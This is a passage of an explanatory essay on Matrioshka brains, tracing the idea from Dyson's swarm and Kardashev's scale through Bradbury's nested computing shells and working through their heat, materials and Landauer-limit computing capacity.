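# Matrioshka brains and the conversion of planets into computronium in Accelerando

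## Where the idea of a star-sized computer came from

A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer as large as a planetary system. It consists of several nested shells of machines orbiting a star, and each shell runs on the heat that the shell inside it gives off. Robert Bradbury, an American technologist trained in microbiology, worked out the idea in the late 1990s and named it after Russian nesting dolls. It reached a wider public through Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which machines take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain.

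A few terms recur in this subject. *Solar luminosity* is the Sun's total power output, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or roughly twenty trillion times what humanity now uses. *Waste heat* is the heat left over when energy is used. A computer turns practically all the power it draws into heat, and in space it can get rid of that heat permanently only by radiating it away. *Computronium* is matter arranged to compute as much as possible for its mass, a design goal that nobody knows how to achieve. An *upload* is a mind copied from a brain and run as software. Uploads are why a giant computer could be thought of as a place to live, since more computing power would give them more room.

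### Dyson's swarm

The physicist Freeman Dyson arrived at the idea of star-enclosing structures while thinking about how to find aliens. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had proposed listening for radio signals from other stars. Dyson wanted a way to find aliens who had no wish to communicate, and suggested looking for their waste heat. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, he explained the reasoning by describing how the Earth looks at night through an infrared telescope. The brightest patches are flares from oil fields, followed by big cities. Any civilisation doing engineering on a huge scale would glow in the same way, whether or not it wanted to communicate.

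Dyson's 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, filled a single page in the journal *Science*. He started from the premise that industry develops very fast compared with the life of a star. Any aliens we saw would therefore probably have existed for millions of years, and he took it as a "reasonable working hypothesis" that they would have expanded until they ran out of matter or energy. In a solar system like ours, he put those limits at the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the Sun's entire output.

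Dyson then used three estimates to argue that using a planet's mass and a star's light was not absurd. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need roughly 10^37 joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would make a layer of 200 grams per square centimetre. The layer would be two to three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight.

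The arithmetic is sound, but the premise about expansion is much weaker, since it assumes that growth continues for thousands of years and that nobody decides to stop. Dyson knew this and wrote that he was describing what may have happened elsewhere. He made no forecast for our own system.

What a distant astronomer would see follows from energy balance. Once the structure has settled at a steady temperature, it must radiate as much power as it absorbs, but from a far larger surface than the star's, so it is far cooler. If it absorbs and emits perfectly and sheds all its heat outward, its temperature is

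$$T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi\sigma R^2}\right)^{1/4}$$

where *L* is the star's luminosity, *R* the radius of the structure and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. For the Sun's luminosity and twice the Earth's distance this gives about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. Dyson's range was 200 to 300 kelvin. Objects at such temperatures shine mostly in the infrared, near a wavelength of 10 microns, and the Earth's atmosphere happens to be transparent there, so telescopes on the ground could already look.

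Dyson told a *Slate* interviewer in 2008 that the structure itself was "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022). He also thought it should carry someone else's name. In Glass Bead's *The Way of the Pacific*, an interview he gave at 93, he said the credit belonged to Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist whose *Star Maker* (1937) contains the original idea.

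People almost immediately pictured Dyson's proposal as a solid shell. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Dyson shell redux*, recalled that *Science News Letter* was calling it a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks, and that several readers wrote to *Science* to object that no such ball could work. Dyson agreed that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and replied that he had in mind "a loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star".

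That answer is physically sound. An orbiting object is in free fall and needs no strength to stay up, because its sideways motion keeps it from dropping into the star. A motionless shell lacks that sideways motion, so its parts press against one another like the stones of a dome. For a thin shell the stress is GMρ/2R, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the star's mass, *R* the shell's radius and ρ the density of the material. For a shell as dense as water at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, that comes to about 2 × 10^11 pascals, hundreds of times what structural steel can bear. Making the shell thicker doesn't help, because the extra material adds as much weight as strength.

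Even an unbreakable shell around a star would drift out of position, as the Pennsylvania State University astronomer Wright (2020) explains in a review of the subject. A uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravitational force on anything inside it, so a star inside exerts no net gravitational force on the sphere either. If a disturbance nudges the shell sideways, nothing pulls it back, and without constant steering it eventually drifts into the star. Wright shows that the pressure of starlight would not keep the shell centred if it let no light out, because that force cancels as well.

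Bradbury gave two different answers to how far Dyson was to blame for the confusion. Bradbury (1999), in *HISTORY: Dyson Shells*, blamed the press, saying Dyson had been "very careful to never use the word 'sphere'". Two years later he called Dyson's paper "rather poorly written" and open to misreading. The second verdict is fairer. Dyson did avoid the noun, but he wrote of "a spherical shell revolving around the sun" and said that it could be "made comfortably habitable", so a reader could reasonably picture a ball. In a second part of the 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson himself traced the confusion to another phrase. He said that science fiction writers had seized on the words "artificial biosphere" and turned an inhabited region into a rigid object. In the later Glass Bead interview he said, "I simply used the wrong words."

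The name "Dyson sphere" stuck, even though Dyson meant a vast number of separate objects that together catch most of a star's light. "Dyson swarm" is a clearer term for that arrangement. Wright uses "Dyson sphere" for any collection of artificial material around a star, whatever its shape, if the material gives off a lot of waste heat.

### Kardashev's scale

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was apparently the first person to print the words "Dyson sphere", in 1964. He wanted to know how powerful a transmitter would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up across interstellar distances, and he sorted civilisations by the power they had available. In *What Kardashev Really Said*, Nielsen (2014) returned to Kardashev's original definitions. A Type I civilisation is near the Earth's level in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II has harnessed the energy of its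 star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Kardashev gave a completed Dyson sphere as his example. Type III controls energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

As Nielsen points out, humanity was at or close to Type I by Kardashev's definition in 1964 and has since gone well past it. Popular accounts usually describe Type I instead as a civilisation that uses all the energy available to its planet, and add that humanity has not reached it. This later reading owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who proposed a graded scale on which Type 1.0 means 10^16 watts and each whole step multiplies the power by ten billion. Sagan put the civilisation of his day at about 0.7.

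A Matrioshka brain around the Sun would be Type II under either definition of Type I, but the choice of definition affects how far away that seems. Kardashev's Type II uses a hundred trillion times the power of his Type I, a step ten thousand times larger than Sagan's. The scale measures only power, not whether a civilisation uses its starlight for farms, radio beacons or thought. Sagan saw this gap and suggested a second scale for stored information, with a letter for each factor of ten, starting from Type A at a million bits.

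### From Jupiter brains to nested shells

Dyson's swarm was a place for living creatures. The idea of turning a whole planet into a computer came from elsewhere, and much of the early discussion took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s movement whose members expected technology to do away with ageing, death and many other limits, including government. When a reporter for The Observer (1995) visited some of them in a flat in Culver City, California, the topics included backup copies of oneself, molecule-sized robots to clean the arteries, and a free state floating on old oil tankers. On their list, a computer with the mass of a planet was an ordinary topic. They called it a *Jupiter brain*, and it would be kept compact so that signals could cross it quickly.

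It is uncertain who first had the idea. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, wrote that the concept arose on the private Extropians list, "most probably by Perry Metzger". In *Re: Meme trace*, Anders Sandberg (1999), a Swedish researcher who was exploring the same ideas alongside Bradbury, instead traced it to Keith Henson, who had talked of converting Jupiter into computing resources to run copies of himself. Sandberg was answering a list member who had first seen the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" in Metzger's messages. He also guessed that Stapledon was the first to write of a planet-sized mind. The two accounts could both be right if Henson had the idea and Metzger the phrase, but they rest on the memories of people on a private list.

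The tone was often playful. In May 1999 one member jokingly proposed that a shell of ultra-dense matter around a dead star would outperform any computer the size of Jupiter. Yudkowsky (1999), now known for his writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence, joked in reply in *>H: Jupiter brain substrate* that serious powers would build with magnetic monopoles, particles that nobody has found.

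Bradbury meant his version seriously. Two months later, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) told the list that Jupiter brains were obsolete. He argued that a body the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that pumping coolant through something so large would waste most of its energy on friction. The temperature formula above supports the first objection. A ball with Jupiter's radius that radiated the Sun's entire output would have a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin, roughly three times that of the Sun's surface. Bradbury did allow that a Jupiter brain might be quicker for a limited set of problems.

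Bradbury's alternative was to spread the computer out and stack it in layers. The innermost swarm computes with starlight and runs hot. It radiates its waste heat to a larger, cooler swarm, which computes with that heat, and so on until the outermost layer releases radiation too cold to be worth catching. Each layer uses whatever form of computronium works best at its temperature, so the design can draw on many of the elements in a planetary system. Most messages travel inward, where the distances are shorter. Bradbury expected a single layer to use about 30 percent of the star's power and a nested set 80 to 90 percent, though he gave the list no derivation of either figure.

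Bradbury's 2004 message is the fullest account of the idea's origins. Dyson supplied the architecture, a swarm on independent orbits. Richard Feynman's lecture on building things at the scale of atoms, given in December 1959, five months before Dyson's paper appeared, suggested how small the working parts might be. So did the work of Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular machines. The nesting came from microbiology, where one organism lives off what another produces. Bradbury wrote this account some years later, but the message of July 1999 supports it, because it already describes each layer as one that "lives off" the waste heat of its warmer neighbour. He wanted a memorable name because he had read somewhere that an idea needs one to catch on, with "black holes" as the model.

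Bradbury also wanted to rescue Dyson's proposal from its critics. At a conference in 1985, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis had argued that Dyson spheres could not exist and that independent structures in space would catch only 1 percent of a star's light. Bradbury could not tell where the figure came from, but suspected that Papagiannis had assumed small artificial worlds with enough gravity for people. He replied that one could "do away with the humans entirely" and fill the orbits with computers. This was the main break with Dyson. Once the inhabitants are software, a swarm needs no soil, air or two-metre floor, and the number it can house depends on how much it can compute.

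Bradbury set out the design at length in a manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*, which he worked on between 1997 and 2000 and called an unreviewed work in progress. He also planned to present the idea at a bioastronomy conference in Hawaii in 1999, which he hoped would make it a "legitimate" (his quotation marks) scientific concept. It never quite gained that status, and twenty years later Wright still classed it as grey literature, meaning writing that circulates outside journals. Bradbury's numbers are therefore only as reliable as the calculations behind them.

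### *Accelerando*

Stross began publishing the stories that became *Accelerando* just under two years after Bradbury announced the name. All nine appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in December 2004. Ace Books published them as a novel in July 2005, in three parts of three chapters each. Kirkus Reviews called it a "fix-up", the trade's word for a novel assembled from stories that first stood alone. Because of this form, the reader sees the solar system change in jumps, with years or decades missing between chapters.

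The book follows three generations of one family through the *singularity*, the point at which artificial minds overtake human ones. It opens in the 2010s with Manfred Macx, who thinks up inventions and gives them away, and spends much of his time avoiding a former partner who wants him to pay his taxes. The middle of the story focuses on their daughter Amber, and much of the end on her son Sirhan.

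Accelerando draws on Bradbury's milieu from the first chapter. In Amsterdam, Manfred meets an investor in "extropian" ventures whom he has known for nearly a decade through a closed mailing list. On the way there, he comes across a news item about researchers in San Diego who are uploading lobsters one neuron at a time. The lobsters are the first uploads in the book. By the later chapters, so many minds run as software that the inner planets have become raw material for the computers that house them.

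## How Bradbury's nested shells would work

Every unit in Bradbury's shells collects its own power, computes with it and gets rid of the heat. Bradbury described the units in his manuscript and then argued over the details on the Extropians list for several years. The general scheme is coherent, but some of his numbers contradict one another, and a few contradict the physics of heat radiation.

### One orbiting unit

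The simplest way to picture a unit is as a flat plate with its front to the star and its back to deep space. The front is the collector for light or heat, and the back is the radiator. The processor and storage sit between them, along with a loop of coolant that carries heat from the processor to the radiator. Bradbury's manuscript adds radiation shielding and lasers for exchanging data with other units.

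The processor takes up very little of this. Bradbury often reasoned from Drexler's design for a mechanical computer, in which molecule-sized rods slide and block one another to do the job of transistors. A one-cubic-centimetre computer of this kind would draw about 100,000 watts, as much as about eighty American homes. Packing many of them together soon becomes impossible because of the heat. In the message *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) quoted Drexler's warning that logic running at 10^12 watts per cubic metre "exceeds any possible means of cooling". He concluded that a solid cubic metre of computronium could not run for very long.

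Drexler proposed cooling the single cubic centimetre with a fluid full of tiny particles that melt as they absorb heat. By the figures in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, melting a cubic micrometre of ice absorbs 306 picojoules, while warming the same volume of water by 10 °C absorbs only 42. Bradbury estimated that even with this coolant, pumping would consume tens of percent of the power in a one-centimetre computer and more than 99.999 percent in a planet-sized one. The fluid already moves at close to the speed of sound. Pushing it harder makes the flow turbulent, which wastes more power, and the thicker pipes needed to hold the pressure conduct heat more slowly.

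Bradbury thought that "ballistic" cooling, in which a stream of particles carries the heat away, might have the highest cooling capacity possible. He estimated that it could increase power density by up to nine orders of magnitude if someone worked out how to load the heat onto the particles, which nobody had done.

Coolant only moves heat around, and the radiator has to get rid of it. A perfectly emitting surface at temperature *T* radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, so its output falls steeply as it cools. To shed the 100,000 watts from a processor the size of a sugar cube, a radiator needs 1.8 square metres at 1,000 kelvin, about 220 square metres at 300 kelvin, and about 17,600 square metres, or two and a half football pitches, at 100 kelvin.

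For this reason Bradbury expected radiators and coolant to outweigh everything else, as he wrote in signed comments on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain*. A rough calculation supports him. The Sun's output could power about 4 × 10^21 of Drexler's cubic-centimetre computers. If they were as dense as diamond, their combined mass would be only about that of one large asteroid.

Bradbury put most of the long-term storage in the cold outer shells and most of the computing in the hot inner ones. Units would keep copies of frequently used data nearby, as ordinary computers do with a cache, so they would seldom have to wait for data from the outer shells.

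Lasers suit the links between units because a beam in a vacuum loses nothing to absorption and needs no cable between moving objects. But the beam spreads as it travels. An infrared beam that starts out a metre wide is a few hundred kilometres wide after travelling the distance from the Sun to the Earth, so a small receiver catches only a tiny fraction of it. Links across the swarm therefore need more power per bit, or much larger mirrors, than links between neighbours.

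The shielding protects against fast particles from the star and from deep space, which flip bits and knock atoms out of place. No amount of shielding stops all of them. Bradbury expected even a mind that had suspended itself to keep using energy to repair cosmic ray damage.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, questioned whether one unit should do all these jobs. In the 1999 exchange he pointed out that, in theory, a computer must give off heat only when it erases information. He proposed a single very cold sphere for computing, which would send its unwanted bits elsewhere for erasure, perhaps to the edge of the civilisation or to black holes. Bradbury found the black holes "very interesting" but rejected the sphere. Space is full of background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, so keeping anything colder takes constant refrigeration. Even at 50 to 100 kelvin the radiators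 are huge, and gathering the processors in one place brings back the pumping problem. These are good objections to the sphere, but they don't address Dai's more general suggestion that collecting energy, computing and erasing could happen in different places.

### Passing the heat outward

The innermost shell receives the Sun's full luminosity. Its collectors turn part of the sunlight into electricity and the rest directly into heat, and the electricity also becomes heat when the processors use it. A shell at a steady temperature radiates all the power it absorbs, so each later shell receives as much power as the first, but at a lower temperature.

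The energy becomes less useful as it moves outward through the shells. An engine can extract work from heat only by letting it flow from something hot to something colder, and each shell uses up part of the available temperature drop. The outermost shell faces deep space. In principle it could be almost as cold as the 2.7-kelvin background, but it could not reach that temperature, because it would then absorb as much heat as it radiated.

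The temperature of a shell fixes its size. Dyson's energy balance, solved for the radius, gives

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{L}{4\pi\sigma T^4}}$$

Since *R* varies as 1/T², a shell at half the temperature has four times the radius and sixteen times the area. The table applies this to the Sun, with distances in astronomical units (1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). The last column gives the size of the radiator that one of Drexler's 100,000-watt computers would need.

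| Shell temperature | Radius | Position | Heat radiated per square metre | Radiator for 100,000 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.155 AU | less than halfway to Mercury | 56,700 W | 1.8 m² |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | just beyond Mars | 459 W | 220 m² |
| 100 K | 15.5 AU | between Saturn and Uranus | 5.7 W | 17,600 m² |
| 63 K | 39 AU | about Pluto's average distance | 0.9 W | 0.11 km² |
| 30 K | 172 AU | more than four times as far as Pluto | 0.05 W | 2.2 km² |
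| 10 K | 1,550 AU | about forty times as far as Pluto | 0.0006 W | 180 km² |

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) gives the example of nested shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin. Bradbury's own count, in the Wikipedia comments, was probably five to ten layers, running from inside Mercury's orbit to outside Pluto's. By the formula, the innermost layer would be hotter than about 630 kelvin and the outermost colder than about 63 kelvin.

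Clever engineering cannot change this relation. In May 2002 Hal Finney, a programmer and early list member, told Bradbury that he didn't see how cooling was relevant, since the star's output and the shell's size determine the temperature. Bradbury largely agreed. He usually chose a coolant first, which fixed the temperature and therefore the radius, while Finney started with the radius and used the same equation to find the temperature.

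The formula assumes that all the heat leaves outward, and Bradbury relied on this too. A hot plate naturally radiates from both faces, so an outer shell would radiate some heat back onto the shell inside it. A commenter on the Wikipedia page argued in 2024 that this would spoil the whole design by insulating the inner shells from cold space.

Back-heating is small if the shells are far apart. A shell that would otherwise sit at 1,000 kelvin, with a 300-kelvin shell around it, must also radiate away the heat it absorbs from the outer shell, so it settles at 1,002 kelvin, where T⁴ = 1,000⁴ + 300⁴. The effect grows as the shells get closer together. If Bradbury's layers ran from 630 down to 63 kelvin in equal ratios, back-heating would warm the innermost by about 3 percent with five layers and 12 percent with ten.

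Wright removed the problem from his calculations with *optical circulators*, devices that send light out through a different port if it comes back along the same path. A shell built with them could accept light from inside without returning any. He offered them as proof that physics allows one-way shells, but did not predict that anyone would build them on this scale.

Bradbury had considered filling the orbits with small Jupiter brains, each with its own layers. But he told the list in July 1999 that each one would heat its neighbours on every side. Past a certain point, the material and power spent on keeping out that heat would cancel the advantage of being compact.

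In *MBrain heat rejection*, the list member spike (2012) raised a more practical objection. He had modelled the swarm in several ways and found that it could not collect a large share of a star's energy without making the inner units too hot for any electronics then known. The formula gives a temperature of about 331 kelvin, or 58 °C, for a single plate at the Earth's distance that radiates from both faces. If plates surround the Sun completely at that distance, their inward faces only heat other plates, and the temperature rises to 394 kelvin, or about 120 °C. That is near the limit for ordinary chips, and every shell closer in is hotter.

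His own alternative was a ring of about 500 trillion plates near the Earth's orbit, each the size of a DVD and weighing about a gram. They would float a metre apart, giving each some 7,000 neighbours within radio range, close to the number of connections he gave for a brain cell. The ring avoids overheating because it catches only about one part in fifty billion of the Sun's light. Bradbury wanted to catch nearly all of it, so he needed other materials to build computers from.

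### Hot materials inside, heat engines outside

Bradbury's rule was that each shell should orbit as close to the star as its material allows, to shorten the distance signals travel. He listed candidate materials, roughly from hot to cold, as titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors.

Silicon comes low on the list because its transistors can't switch off when they get too hot. A transistor can block current only while most electrons lack the energy to cross the material's *band gap*, the step between being bound and being free to move. Heat supplies that energy, and in hot silicon it frees so many electrons that current keeps flowing. Silicon carbide has about three times silicon's band gap and diamond about five times, so they can work at much higher temperatures. NASA engineers have run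 silicon carbide chips at 500 °C for a year. A complete shell at that temperature would have a radius of 0.26 AU, inside Mercury's orbit.

Titanium carbide and aluminium oxide suit the hottest shells because they melt at about 3,400 and 2,300 kelvin, but neither would make an ordinary transistor, since the first conducts electricity much as a metal does and the second is an insulator. They make more sense as the rods and housings of a mechanical computer like Drexler's, or as structure around something else. Even parts that survive the heat may not compute reliably in it. A Matrioshka brain would contain both fast, hot designs that make errors and slow, cold ones that make almost none, a distinction Bradbury attributes to Sandberg.

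The choice of materials depends on supply as well as melting point. Tungsten tolerates extreme heat but is scarce, and Bradbury suspected that a shortage of some elements would limit the gallium arsenide layers. Carbides, nitrides and oxides looked more promising because the outer planets could supply plenty of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, once someone had moved these elements inward. Iron could serve as a liquid coolant in the hottest shells, as iron oxide radiators in the middle ones and perhaps as magnetic memory in the coldest.

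Iron melts at 1,811 kelvin, so a shell cooled with liquid iron could be no more than 0.047 AU from the Sun, about ten times the Sun's radius. Bradbury had not settled on one plan, because he also expected to ship titanium outward, although titanium carbide was at the hot end of his earlier list.

The collectors also change from shell to shell. A solar cell works when a photon has enough energy to lift an electron across the band gap. Photons that can do this in silicon carry about 77 percent of the energy in sunlight. An inner shell can use the same principle, though at 1,000 kelvin it would need a material with a much wider gap.

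The second shell runs on heat from the first, which is harder to convert to electricity than sunlight. Only about a thousandth of the heat radiated by a shell at 1,000 kelvin comes as photons with enough energy for silicon solar cells, and practically none of the heat from a shell at 300 kelvin does. Cells with a narrower band gap would capture more, but their own heat would also push electrons across the gap, far outnumbering those freed by the incoming light. Such cells could perhaps work in the second shell if the designers kept them cool, but they become steadily less practical farther out.

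A heat engine has no such threshold. It needs only a hot side and a cold side, and its maximum efficiency, the *Carnot limit*, is 1 − T_cold/T_hot. An ideal engine fed by a 1,000-kelvin shell and cooled to 300 kelvin could turn 70 percent of the heat into work, and one running between 300 and 100 kelvin could turn 67 percent. An engine that reaches the Carnot limit runs infinitely slowly, so Wright also used a more realistic formula for engines at full power, 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), which gives about 45 and 42 percent for the same temperatures. These efficiencies alone don't determine whether a chain of such engines would do more computing than a single cold shell.

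These efficiencies are possible only if each unit has mirrors to concentrate the incoming heat onto a small, hot absorber. By the time heat from the 1,000-kelvin shell has spread out to 1.7 AU, it is 123 times weaker, and a plain plate facing it would warm only to about 300 kelvin. That is no warmer than the engine's cold side, so the engine would produce no power. Because of the mirrors, outer units would be large, thin structures with an engine somewhere near the middle.

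### Other ways to supply the power

Bradbury's standard scheme passed heat outward from shell to shell, but he also considered two others. One was to concentrate infrared light much more strongly, to "10,000 suns", and generate electricity from it. Mirrors cannot do this, because they can never make a spot brighter than the surface the light came from, though Bradbury expected only a huge loss of efficiency. The surface of a 1,000-kelvin shell gives off about 42 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth, so mirrors could concentrate its light to at most about 42 suns. Reaching 10,000 would take a source at about 3,900 kelvin, which is hotter than the melting point of anything on his list.

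The other scheme had no central star, so processors could fill the middle and sit closer together. A brain of this kind in a globular cluster, a dense ball of many thousands of old stars, could absorb starlight from outside and control how much it took in. Bradbury admitted that he had not worked out the overhead of carrying power in to the centre and heat back out. His estimate for pumping coolant through a planet-sized computer suggests that this overhead would be severe.

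### From a small hot brain to a large cold one

A Matrioshka brain would start small and hot, and grow outward. Bradbury thought a first approximation could be built from Mercury alone, with units orbiting almost edge to edge. As machines took apart the other planets, they would sort the elements and move each to the orbit where it was most useful. New shells would go on the outside, where there was room for large radiators, and would serve mostly as storage, so a brain would get colder as it aged.

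The last source of material is the star. In the Wikipedia comments, Bradbury proposed to take matter out of the Sun, keep the heavier elements for building and put most of the hydrogen and helium back. He thought this would make the Sun smaller and cooler, lengthen its life and let the computing shells move inward. It would probably have the opposite effect, because heavy elements help trap heat inside a star, and stars with fewer of them shine more brightly than others of the same mass. Dimming the Sun would require removing hydrogen without returning it.

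The manuscript describes the final stage as a brain colder than 30 kelvin with a radius of 5 AU, about Jupiter's distance from the Sun. By the radius formula, the Sun is currently too luminous for this. A shell at 5 AU that passes on the Sun's full luminosity has a temperature of 176 kelvin. To reach 30 kelvin, the shell would need a radius of 172 AU or a source about 1,200 times dimmer, a factor of (176/30)⁴.

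The figures can be made to fit, but not for a brain that runs on all the Sun's present light. Removing about nine-tenths of the Sun's mass would leave a red dwarf of roughly the right dimness, but Bradbury cited an estimate that dismantling a star like the Sun would take about 300 million years. Alternatively, the units at 5 AU could have radiators 1,200 times the area of their collectors, but a shell of them would have room to catch less than a thousandth of the sunlight. Bradbury described something like this in December 1999, when he suggested running superconducting bodies the size of small planets on much less power.

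In the same message, he contradicted the 5 AU figure. He wrote that superconducting layers handling the Sun's full power would need radiators beyond the orbits of the outer planets, which is consistent with the formula.

His later figures have similar problems. In 2002 he described outer shells cooled by nitrogen at about 63 kelvin, neon at 24 and hydrogen at 14, roughly the lowest temperatures at which each stays liquid. He gave the nitrogen shell a width of about 3 light-hours, but the formula gives a radius of 39 AU and a width of nearly 11 light-hours. For a shell one degree warmer than the cosmic background he gave 2.4 light-years, but the correct value is about 0.4. He seems to have used 1 kelvin in the equation instead of 3.7, since a shell at 1 kelvin would have a radius of 2.4 light-years.

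These slips don't undermine the basic design, but they matter for how large it could grow. The neon and hydrogen shells would have radii of about 270 and 790 AU, and by Bradbury's own estimate the radiators for even the nitrogen shell would need twice the mass of all the planets. He told a list member that getting larger had "diminishing returns on investment", and he remarked in the manuscript that small, hot brains might be better than large, cold ones.

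## Whether nested shells compute more than one shell

In 2023 Wright showed that nested shells compute no more than a single shell at the temperature of the outermost one, if their computers work at the limits of efficiency. Their total output depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. An ideal engine in each outer shell could turn around 70 percent of the incoming heat back into work, but this adds no computation overall because erasing information takes more energy in a hot place than in a cold one.

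### The Landauer limit

The logical operation AND outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs might have been 00, 01 or 10, and a computer that keeps only the output has lost track of which. At the microscopic level, though, physics never merges two different states into one. The missing information must still be somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer at temperature *T* gives off when it erases one bit:

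$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and at 10 kelvin it is thirty times smaller.

The limit applies to erasing information, though many people misremember it as applying to every step of a computation. John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that each logical operation requires kT ln 2 of energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why that was wrong. The NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output. Because NOT loses no information, it has no minimum energy requirement.

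Bérut and colleagues confirmed Landauer's figure experimentally in 2012. They held a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap with two wells, representing 0 and 1, and pushed it into the same well wherever it started. The more slowly they did this, the closer the heat released came to kT ln 2.

Erasing a bit takes energy because it must add *entropy* to the surroundings. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer knows about a system. Heat *Q* at temperature *T* carries entropy Q/T, so the minimum heat from erasing a bit, kT ln 2, carries k ln 2 of entropy at any temperature. Computers usually get rid of this entropy as heat. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) cites Bérut's experiment alongside a 2011 paper by Vaccaro and Barnett, who argued that a computer could use another conserved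 quantity instead, such as the spin of particles. A shell in orbit would need an enormous supply of particles with aligned spins to do that, so in practice it has to radiate heat.

### Counting erasures around a star

The first of the two steps in Wright's calculation is the energy balance from the previous sections. A shell at a steady temperature radiates the star's whole luminosity *L*, so its size determines its temperature *T*.

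The second step is to do the same accounting for entropy. Radiation from a surface at temperature *T* carries 4/3 × L/T of entropy per second. The light arriving from a star at temperature *T*\* brings in 4/3 × L/T\*, which is much less because the star is much hotter. The difference is the entropy that the shell can create each second without heating up. If all of it comes from erasing bits, the rate of erasure is

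$$r = \frac{1}{k\ln 2}\left(\frac{4}{3}\frac{L}{T} - \frac{4}{3}\frac{L}{T_*}\right) = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{L}{kT\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right)$$

The last bracketed term is the Carnot limit for an engine running between the star's temperature and the shell's. For a star with the Sun's luminosity and a surface temperature of 6,000 kelvin, one shell at 300 kelvin can perform 1.69 × 10^47 erasures a second.

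The factor of 4/3 arises because light exerts pressure, and so carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing through a wall at the same temperature. It appears to let the machine beat Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per bit. Wright suggests picturing some of the waste heat as leaving at an effective temperature below that of the surface. A machine that used the full kT ln 2 for every bit would reach 1.27 × 10^47.

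A second shell at 1,000 kelvin, placed inside the first, performs 0.44 × 10^47 erasures a second by the same formula. It passes on all the energy it receives as radiation at 1,000 kelvin, which carries six times as much entropy per joule as the starlight did. The outer shell can therefore add less entropy of its own, and its rate drops to 1.24 × 10^47. Together the two shells perform 1.69 × 10^47 erasures a second, the same as the outer shell did alone.

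The match holds whatever temperatures are chosen. Apart from constants, the inner shell's rate is 1/T₁ − 1/T\* and the outer shell's is 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The inner temperature T₁ cancels when the rates are added, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T\*. With more shells, every temperature between the star's and the outermost shell's cancels in the same way.

Putting a 300-kelvin shell around an existing 1,000-kelvin one would almost quadruple total computing. The whole gain comes from having colder radiators, so removing the inner shell afterwards would not reduce the total. Bradbury's plan to build outward makes it easy to credit the nesting instead. A builder could also move some of the work inward for other reasons, such as shorter signal delays, without reducing the total.

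*From Earthbound to Stars* (2025) calculates the Landauer-limit capacity of a Matrioshka brain for each of several shell materials, assuming that all the power goes into computing. Each figure is an upper limit for one shell at one temperature. Because of the same cancellation, adding these figures together for a brain with several shells would count the same entropy budget more than once.

Bradbury's estimate that a single layer would use only about 30 percent of the star's power also looks too low, because an ideal shell at 300 kelvin turns 95 percent of the starlight into work.

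### Engines that fall short

Real engines waste some of the temperature drop. Wright modelled this with the formula for engines at full power, 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot), and found that the waste favours a single shell over nested ones, even though an outer shell could seemingly use what an inner one wasted. In the table, the first two columns of numbers give erasures per second in units of 10^47, and the last gives the work that ideal engines would deliver to the computers, as a multiple of the star's luminosity.

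| Arrangement | Erasures, ideal engines | Erasures, engines at full power | Work, ideal engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K shell alone | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 300 K shell alone | 1.69 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 K shell inside a 300 K shell | 1.69 | 1.12 | 1.53 |

With engines at full power, adding the inner shell reduces total computation by 19 percent. The star and the outermost shell determine how much entropy the whole system can create. Wasteful engines create some of that entropy without erasing any information, and this wasted share is larger with nested shells. Wright proved that nesting also reduces total computation for any engine with an efficiency of 1 − (T_cold/T_hot)^m, where *m* is less than 1.

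Wright concludes that there is no reason to build inner shells "regardless of the efficiency model", which is slightly too strong because the proof covers only that one family of formulas. If both shells were stuck at 30 percent efficiency whatever their temperatures, perhaps because nobody could build a better collector, the 300-kelvin shell alone would perform 0.53 × 10^47 erasures a second. Adding the inner shell would raise the total to 0.69 × 10^47. Nesting could therefore help builders whose equipment was inefficient enough, though they would gain far more by improving the outer shell's engines.

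### When several shells do help

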